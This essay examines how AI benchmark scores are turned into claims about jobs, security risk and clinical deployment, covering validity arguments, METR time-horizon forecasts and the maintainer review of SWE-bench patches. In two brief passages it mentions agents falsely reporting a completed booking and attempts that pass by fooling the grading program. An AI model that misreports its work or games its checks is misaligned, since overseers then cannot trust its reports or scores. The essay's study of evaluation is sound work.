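# From AI Benchmark Scores to Claims About Jobs, Risk and Deployment

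## How a test score becomes a claim about the world

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The practice took shape in the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA needed a way to measure progress. It had funded years of work on problems such as machine translation and object recognition, and researchers had delivered far less than they promised. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA set a concrete problem, published data for it, and tested every entrant on further data that the entrants had not seen. A well-known later example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A model's score is the share of digits it identifies correctly, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

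A high MNIST score supports the conclusion that a model will read similar handwritten digits about equally well. People now draw much larger conclusions from benchmarks, such as that a model will take over an occupation, that it is dangerous, or that a hospital can start using it. Each of these conclusions takes several inferences from the score, and each inference rests on assumptions that the benchmark did not test. A weak inference can make the final claim an underestimate as well as an overestimate.

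### Running and grading a model

In the simplest kind of test, the tester gives a model a question and compares the answer with a key. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. An agent opens files, runs code, looks at the result and chooses its next action. Engineers call the software that lets it do this a harness or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, and a trial as one attempt at a task. The grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides how well the attempt went.

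Benchmark attempts are hard to grade correctly. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so a careful grader checks the database for the reservation. Grading programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. AI models handle open-ended work better, but their grades vary from run to run, and someone has to check them against the grades of human experts, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic gives an example of a flawed grading rule. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the rule counted the attempt as a failure.

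Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, offer a fuller example of the whole procedure. They built 130 tasks from 35 occupations. In one, for a news reporter, the agent receives water-quality spreadsheets, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency and several years of surveillance data, and must work out which communities exceeded the safety thresholds and put together material for publication. The agent works alone in a folder, has 60 minutes, and leaves its finished files in an output directory. Another model then grades them against a checklist that averages 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. The criteria sit in groups called rubrics, each following a line of reasoning that an expert would go through, and a rubric earns its points only if every criterion in it passes. The score for a task is

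$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of rubric $r$, and $z_r$ is 1 if the whole rubric passes and 0 if it does not. Suppose a task has rubrics worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the agent fails only the one worth 3. It scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The published figure is the average over all tasks. In May 2026 the best result on the harder half of the benchmark was 45.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7 running in a harness called Claude Code.

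The 45.9% is an average of partial marks, whereas many benchmarks report a success rate, the share of attempts that the scoring rule counts as correct. An agent could score 45.9% by getting a little under half of every task right and completing none of them. The score depends on the harness as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% in Claude Code and 30.6% in another harness, OpenClaw. The score also depends on which tasks were included. Li and colleagues kept a task only if the agents they tried had, between them, passed more than 90% of its rubrics, which removes faulty checklists but also work that was beyond every agent.

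According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, all one can conclude from a score without further argument is the model's expected performance on new items from the same source. Even that requires three conditions. The test items must be independent of the model, which means its developers must not have trained it on them. The items must be drawn independently from one population. There must be enough of them for the average score to be stable.

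### Three claims and their missing steps

One example of a claim about the world is "this model will replace accountants". Mercor, the company behind the APEX-Accounting benchmark, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of the benchmark's tasks without AI. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts across four tasks and took less than ten minutes each time, while most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models scored below the accountants' average.

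This is a striking result, and Barton confines it to "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks". To reach replacement, somebody has to add that:

- the model does as well on the full tasks, with incomplete records and clients who change their minds;
- it goes on doing so month after month;
- its remaining mistakes cost less than it saves;
- such tasks fill enough of the job that a firm can do without the accountant, instead of giving that person other work;
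- firms buy the system and reorganise around it;
- cheaper accounting does not lead clients to order a good deal more of it.

Barton starts from the same difficulty, noting that scores have risen sharply while AI has added little, if anything, to measured US productivity growth.

The claim "this model makes attacks easier" requires different assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This result implies easier attacks only if the competition's software resembles what criminals target, finding a flaw is a large part of the work of exploiting it, and attackers do better with the agent than with the tools they already have. Defenders can also run the same agent and repair the flaws first, and according to the report, it is uncertain which side gains more.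 The report also documents that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, which is evidence about the world that doesn't depend on the competition result.

The third claim is "this model is ready for clinics". *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues. Given complete case descriptions in a single message, language models identified the medical condition 95% of the time. People who used the models as assistants, in conversation, identified it 34% of the time, no better than people who had no model. Anyone who concluded from the 95% figure that the models were ready for clinics would have assumed that patients describe symptoms as doctors do, put everything in one message, and accept the right answer when they get it. They would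 also have assumed that a correct diagnosis leads to better care.

### The chain from score to employment

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. For claims about employment, the gap breaks down into a chain with eight stages:

1. Score: the model succeeds at some rate on the benchmark's tasks.
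2. Real task: it does about as well on the work those tasks stand for.
3. Dependable performance: it succeeds nearly every time, across repeats and small changes to the task.
4. Acceptable error cost: the remaining errors, including the labour of finding and repairing them, cost less than the model saves.
5. More output: faster tasks add up to more finished work from a person or a firm.
6. Changed jobs: the tasks make up enough of a job that employers redraw it or drop it.
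7. Adoption: employers use the system widely, and for much of the work.
8. Employment: fewer people work in the occupation, or their pay falls, once prices and demand have adjusted.

The order is partly a convenience, since a firm may well adopt a tool long before the tool changes anyone's job. Some arguments also start partway along the chain. Forecasters often begin with a trend, such as the growth of time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate), which adds a prediction to the start of the chain. Economists may start near stage 6 with exposure, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

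Deployment claims use the chain only through stage 4. A hospital considering a diagnostic assistant needs to know that it works dependably on the hospital's own patients and that its errors are tolerable. Whether the assistant will raise national output or put anyone out of work is a separate question. The hospital then has to decide whether to use it, weighing its own values and the alternatives.

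Claims about risk branch off earlier, after stage 2. They depend first on uplift, the difference AI makes to a person's result compared with working without it, and then on how attackers and defenders each use the system. Reliability matters less here because an attacker can often discard nine failures and use the tenth attempt, so a model far too erratic for a clinic could still be dangerous.

### Kane's argument-based validity

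Researchers in educational testing faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Schools and employers act on test scores, and testing researchers have argued for decades over what makes such use "valid". Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature gave plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but very little on which evidence to collect.

Kane proposed validating interpretations of test scores rather than the tests themselves. The evaluator first writes out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, including the parts that usually go unstated. Each inference needs a warrant, which is a reason to think that this kind of inference holds, and evidence that the warrant applies in the case at hand. The interpretation is valid to the extent that the whole argument is plausible.

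Kane's paper gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test consistently measures the algebra students need for calculus, and that the pass mark is set sensibly. It also assumes, probably without noticing, that the remedial course teaches what the weaker students lack and that the stronger ones would gain little from it. So even if the test measured algebra perfectly, the placement could still fail because the remedial course was bad.

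Later guides for medical educators turn the method into a routine. *Validation of educational assessments* follows the inferences from an observed performance to a score, from there to performance across the test setting, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* advises putting the effort into the most questionable assumptions, wherever they fall. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapt Kane's approach to machine learning, compress it into a formula:

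$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measurement $M$ and the assumptions $A$ together imply the inference $I$. Drawing a stronger inference from the same measurement therefore requires stronger assumptions.

The first step in applying the method to the clinic claim is to define the claim precisely, since "ready for clinics" could mean many things. Benchmark builders often skip this step. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, 21.7% of which came with no definition of what they claimed to measure. One usable version of the clinic claim is that patients who consult this model will identify their condition more often than patients who do not.

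The scoring inference looks fairly secure. Seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience wrote and reviewed the cases, which is a decent reason to trust the answer key. The step to real life is less secure because it assumes that patients using the model will do roughly as well as the model did alone. Raman and colleagues tested that step by dropping its assumptions one at a time.

| How the model received the case | Conditions identified | Loss in percentage points |
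|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' own words, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients' own words, several messages | 64% | 19 |
| People in the trial, making the final decision themselves | 34% | 30 |

A better benchmark could have revealed the first 31 points of loss, because they concern the conversation itself. The last 30 depend on what people do with the answer, and measuring that requires a study with human participants. Raman and colleagues warn that the split between the 12 and the 19 depends on the order in which one drops the assumptions, and that the figures may not apply to other settings.

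The interpretation therefore fails for the patients in this trial. A narrower interpretation, that the models can usually name the condition from a complete description, still holds. The trial does not show whether the models would help doctors, who can write such descriptions themselves.

### Unsupported claims and false ones

Kane later repeated the maxim that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". When nobody has shown that a step holds, the argument gives little reason to believe what comes after it, but the conclusion may still be true. Reynolds (2026), who applies Kane's ideas to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, therefore classes an inference as supported, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or too imprecise. Bean and colleagues' trial defeated the claim about patients. The claim that Claude Opus 5 will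 replace accountants is unresolved on Barton's evidence, which covers only simplified tasks.

Better evidence can also come from outside the chain. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that samples its own research requests and counts the defects left in the memos after its lawyers have reviewed them. If the count is low enough, the firm has good grounds for using the tool on that work, even if the model scored badly on a legal benchmark or the argument from that benchmark was poor.

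Low scores need the same care. Concluding from the 45.9% on JobBench that office jobs are safe requires assuming that results on test tasks carry over to real ones and that the test brought out the best the model could do. Li and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest added 7 points.

They are unusually clear about the limits of their scores. They designed the dataset to compare models, not to approve them for deployment. They say that using it to decide whether AI can take over people's jobs is "strictly not recommended", and they extend the warning to professional judgments and to unsupervised use in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The tasks are digital, centred on the United States and rely heavily on documents. They exclude physical work, live collaboration and months-long projects within an organisation.

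Li and colleagues' choice of tasks limits the inference further. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties, and kept only duties that scored above 3. Even a score of 100% on JobBench would therefore show only that a model can do work people would be glad to hand over, because the test excludes the duties they would rather keep.

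## From scores over time to a forecast

Most claims about jobs and danger concern models that nobody has built yet. Forecasters estimate how those models will score by plotting existing models' scores against their release dates and extending the line. Percentage scores are poorly suited to this because they can barely rise once models pass 95% on a benchmark, and scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it start again near the bottom.

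METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed the time horizon, a scale with no upper limit, measured in hours of human work. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the New York Times compared the resulting chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped to start a campaign for slowing AI development.

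### Timing people, then models

From January to November 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates the length of each task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If nobody produced a usable time, METR relies mostly on an expert's estimate.

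Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for attempts that passed by fooling the program. The calculation does not include the time the model takes, though the model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

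Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person and $p$ is the model's predicted chance of completing it. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $b$ controls how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$$

The 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon when $b = 2$, a quarter of it when $b = 1$, and a sixteenth when $b = 0.5$. A model with a high slope completes nearly every task up to some length and then fails abruptly, while one with a low slope fails some easy tasks and completes some very long ones. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, the latter as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a slope of about 0.8.

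The 50% is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic vertical axis so that every doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie along a straight line, growth is exponential, and its slope gives the doubling time.

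### What METR says a horizon does not mean

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the human labour it takes. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run before it goes wrong, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for two hours. In a January 2026 post for METR, Kwa wrote that people often overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

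An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's day of work. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would have finished sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Horizons vary widely between kinds of work, too. Using the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

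Even within software, a firm whose model has a ten-hour horizon can't hand it every task under ten hours, because work that succeeds only half the time is often useless. METR's suite is far too small to estimate a horizon at 99% success. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

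### From seven-month to four-month doublings

The 2025 paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. Growth has been faster for newer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same forum, put their doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The statistician's critique *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's method on the 228-task suite. Kwa's January post says horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out, which is also a doubling about every 3.5 months.

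Anyone extrapolating a trend therefore has to decide how much of the past to use. Cotra (2026) describes misjudging this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra started from the older trend, allowed for a possible speed-up, and guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, and by March the forecast already looked too low.

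By then the suite was running out of tasks. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR updated the suite in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Growth on tasks that a program can check remains exponential. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on work relevant to AI research.

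Models did worse where the work called for judgment. In one exercise, they designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers marked the designs. The researchers rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although by the same account METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

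The evaluation-design result records progress, but only on a scale of a few verbal grades, so nobody can compute a doubling time from it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A forecaster who applies the measured doubling time to AI's ability to choose research directions or manage a team is assuming that these abilities improve as fast as debugging.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

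Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the question is when horizons will reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month. The number of doublings required is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{40} \approx 2.06$$

This takes 7.2 months at one doubling every 3.5 months, or 14.4 months at the older rate of one every seven months. The 2025 paper forecast the same milestone for 2030, based on the slower trend and the horizons at the time.

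The forecast depends on the present horizon, the doubling time and the assumption that the doubling time stays constant. An error in the present horizon shifts the forecast by the same amount however distant the target. If the true figure were 20 hours, the forecast date would be one doubling later, or 3.5 months at the faster rate. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. For a horizon of three working years, about 6,000 hours, the two rates give dates more than two years apart.

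### Few long tasks and rough human times

The present horizon is hard to measure precisely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the 228-task suite, counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. Because the data on long tasks is so limited, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

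The human times are noisy as well. Alexander Barry, who reanalysed the data for METR in March 2026, compared people who had completed the same task and concluded that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor is four for expert estimates. This noise biases the best models' time horizons upwards. The tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated, so a model that completes them gets credit for more human labour than it replaced. Barry's correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

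A handful of tasks can make a similar difference. METR keeps most of its suite secret, and on the secret tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. The model did exceptionally well on a few published tasks that involve optimising code. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the drop shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite.

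The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Barry showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although its performance was strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves cut recent 50% horizons by as much as 35% and raise 80% horizons by as much as 100%. METR's headline 50% figure may therefore be too high and its 80% figure too low.

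Barry also found that a single slope shared by all the models predicted unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated this. If a model's 80% horizon is unusually short given its 50% horizon, the model may just have been unlucky on a few tasks.

### Why the doubling time is steadier

None of this changes the trend much. If every horizon on the chart is too high by the same factor, the whole line sits too high, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, is unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks from older models to newer ones can change the doubling time.

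*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in November by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. METR discards the attempts in which people failed. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, likewise observed that many alternatives to the logistic curve fit the data reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend.

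Kwa still defends a view close to this. He considers the paper's most important results to be the slope of the long-run trend, with the horizon doubling every six or seven months, and the date it implies for a one-month horizon. He considers the exact horizon of any particular model much less important. Because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, even quite large errors in timing them barely change the slope. For example, it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

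The evidence for the recent acceleration is weaker. Kwa, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longest tasks have estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates would affect only the newest models, and METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks, and correcting them would change the doubling time. Whether the doubling time is seven months or three and a half therefore depends on the tasks with the least human data.

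### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Readers who see a line on a logarithmic scale may treat every doubling as the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether this holds on METR's tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems.

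The spline is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two or three minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curves did, with most of the improvement coming from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

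Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each system without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores followed METR's published horizons almost exactly, so the trend is not just a by-product of the flat stretch. They worry about tasks longer than those they studied, where the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again. If 200-hour tasks turned out to be barely harder for models than 50-hour ones, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen horizons. If they were much harder, progress would seem to stall.

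Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no natural scale. Temperature has one because each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. If one person scores six out of ten on a maths test and another scores four, that is some evidence that the first is better at maths, but it would be silly to conclude that they are "50% better". Lewis thinks AI measures can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

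Lewis's best evidence is a comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, somewhat as an IQ test does. AI progress looks like a fairly steady straight line on that index but like an explosion on a chart of horizons in hours. Lewis calls these essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, since METR's horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's task suite. If models pass a few more tasks each month, their horizons in hours will grow exponentially. It would also be odd to treat hours as literal units of capability, because the step from Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would then be larger than all the AI progress before it.

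This is a good argument against statements such as "AI is becoming twice as capable every four months". It is weaker against a forecast that models will complete half of a given set of month-long tasks by a given date, because someone can check that forecast without knowing what a unit of capability is, provided the tasks exist.

### How AI 2027 and the AI Futures model arrive at dates

The best-known use of the trend is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It extends METR's line but assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, so horizons grow faster than exponentially and within a few years reach tasks that take people several years. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later built a fuller model that predicts, among other things, when an "Automated Coder" will arrive.

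The argument for expecting doubling times to shorten is that an AI that could do anything a person can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some stage. Kwa considers this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins or how sharp it is, and past data give little help. METR found that a plain exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the data from the 228-task suite and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

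A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$d\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months. With $d = 3.5$ and $r = 0.9$, so that each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, the total for infinitely many doublings is only 35 months. The table starts from the same supposed 40-hour horizon as before and changes one assumption at a time.

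| Assumption | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 6,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 7.2 | 25 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 14.4 | 51 |
| 3.5 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker | 6.8 | 19 |
| 3.5 months at first, each doubling 10% slower | 7.6 | 35 |
| Every 3.5 months, but today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 11.4 | 30 |
| Every 3.5 months, requiring 80% success, with GPT-5's slope | 15.8 | 34 |

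The date for the one-month target depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster requires and hardly at all on the shape of the curve. For the three-year target, the shape alone moves the date by 16 months. The AI Futures model extends further into the future and is more sensitive to the shape. Kwa reports that one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which governs how strongly growth accelerates, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, so a date from such a model mostly reflects what its user believes about that parameter.

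The original AI 2027 curve initially predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that its accelerating line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. These results count against the curve's timing but don't rule out a later acceleration. A few months afterwards, Cotra found that a forecast built largely on the old, steady rate had been too cautious.

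There are also arguments for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* outlines a possible return to seven-month doublings and notes that the chart covers coding, which AI companies have focused on. By contrast, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that any fixed success rate understates progress because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A model could therefore match people on month-long projects well before it completed half of them. The post estimates that models would reach human-level horizons during 2026, but acknowledges that METR needs better data on how often people fail.

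At these lengths, it becomes unclear what a forecast of the time horizon means. The tasks behind the original trend are all self-contained, whereas people who spend months on a project usually work with others. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or could do the whole job alone. Kwa concludes that METR's tasks cannot be used to answer this, because none of them involves a conversation with a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that this is already a problem, and that on real work inside OpenAI and Google, horizons at 80% success fall far short of what these extrapolations predict.

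## From test tasks to real tasks

Naam's complaint concerns the second stage of the chain, the assumption that a model does about as well on real work as on a benchmark's tasks. This assumption can fail in four ways: the benchmark may sample the wrong tasks, it may use tidier versions of the right ones, the grader may accept work that an employer would reject, or the score may partly reflect leaked answers and faulty test items. Testing researchers treat all of these as problems of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

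Scores can also come out too low. A model may lack a tool that any employee would have, or work from a clumsy prompt, or write good code that a badly designed test rejects.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database divides the American workforce into 923 occupations and lists the tasks in each, 18,797 in all. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, the company Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and used a language model to match each test prompt to the O\*NET tasks it resembled. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this definition the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

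Benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and nine of 62 in education and libraries. Benchmark builders have tended to start with the largest labour markets. They have tested many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. An occupation counts as covered even if only one of its tasks is tested. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including advising clients, presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants, but the whole profession would count as covered if a benchmark tested only contract drafting.

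Mercor calls the results provisional, and several of its choices lower coverage. It left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, and it capped the number of benchmarks in each group of occupations so that software engineering would not dominate. It took the matching method from Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, who in 2026 mapped 43 benchmarks with more than 72,000 tasks. They also found that developers of AI agents focus on programming far out of proportion to its share of employment and pay.

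A benchmark that covers every task O\*NET lists for an occupation could still miss part of the job, because O\*NET is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper based on interviews with people in six occupations, who mentioned a total of 79 tasks that the database lacks.

Models may still do well on the other 95% of tasks, and some of those are probably easy for them. But a forecaster who applies scores from software and law to teaching or nursing has almost no data on whether those scores carry over, and could overestimate or underestimate how well models would do there.

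### Tidied tasks

Even a benchmark that covers the right task may present it differently from how people meet it at work. Barton makes clear that the accounting tasks on which Claude Opus 5 scored 100% were simplified and well defined. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tries to be more realistic by giving agents 50 simulated tax assignments, with 1,789 files in total, in which instructions are incomplete and records conflict. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it has some interest in finding gaps, but its main example is a good one.

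A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she would still meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of gains from tax. It didn't mention that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, because she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. A grader with an answer key to Anna's question would pass this response, but an accountant would want her to know about the deadline because property sales often run late.

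Noticing what the client forgot to ask takes judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues likewise found models weaker where research calls for it.

Cleaning up a task for a benchmark can also make it harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that reports of software problems come out of long exchanges between the people on a project. A model taking a benchmark usually can't ask what a vague request means, as an employee could, so it fails when it doesn't guess what was wanted.

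### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely cited coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before it was fixed, and writes a patch. A program then runs a set of tests on the patched code. In an actual project, a maintainer then decides whether to merge a patch that passes its tests.

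In March 2026 METR published a study of how many patches maintainers would accept. It hired four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, dating from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which were human. For each patch they decided whether to merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

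The human patches served as a control. The projects had merged all of them in real life, yet the maintainers now accepted only 68%, which shows how much these decisions vary between reviewers and occasions. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by the human one. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate would be

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50$$

or 50%. The reasoning is that even a model whose patches were all as good as the human ones would have got only 68% of them past these reviewers.

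Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test scores after the correction (standard error 2.7), and 34.9 points below without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had only stylistic faults, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The results were similar when METR also counted patches that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

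The correction rests on 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true human rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Working back from METR's averages gives a gap of about 16 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size. METR also assumed that the tests were right to reject the patches that failed them. It checked this on 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

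Merge rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would matter to anyone extrapolating a trend. METR treats this as weak evidence. When it kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

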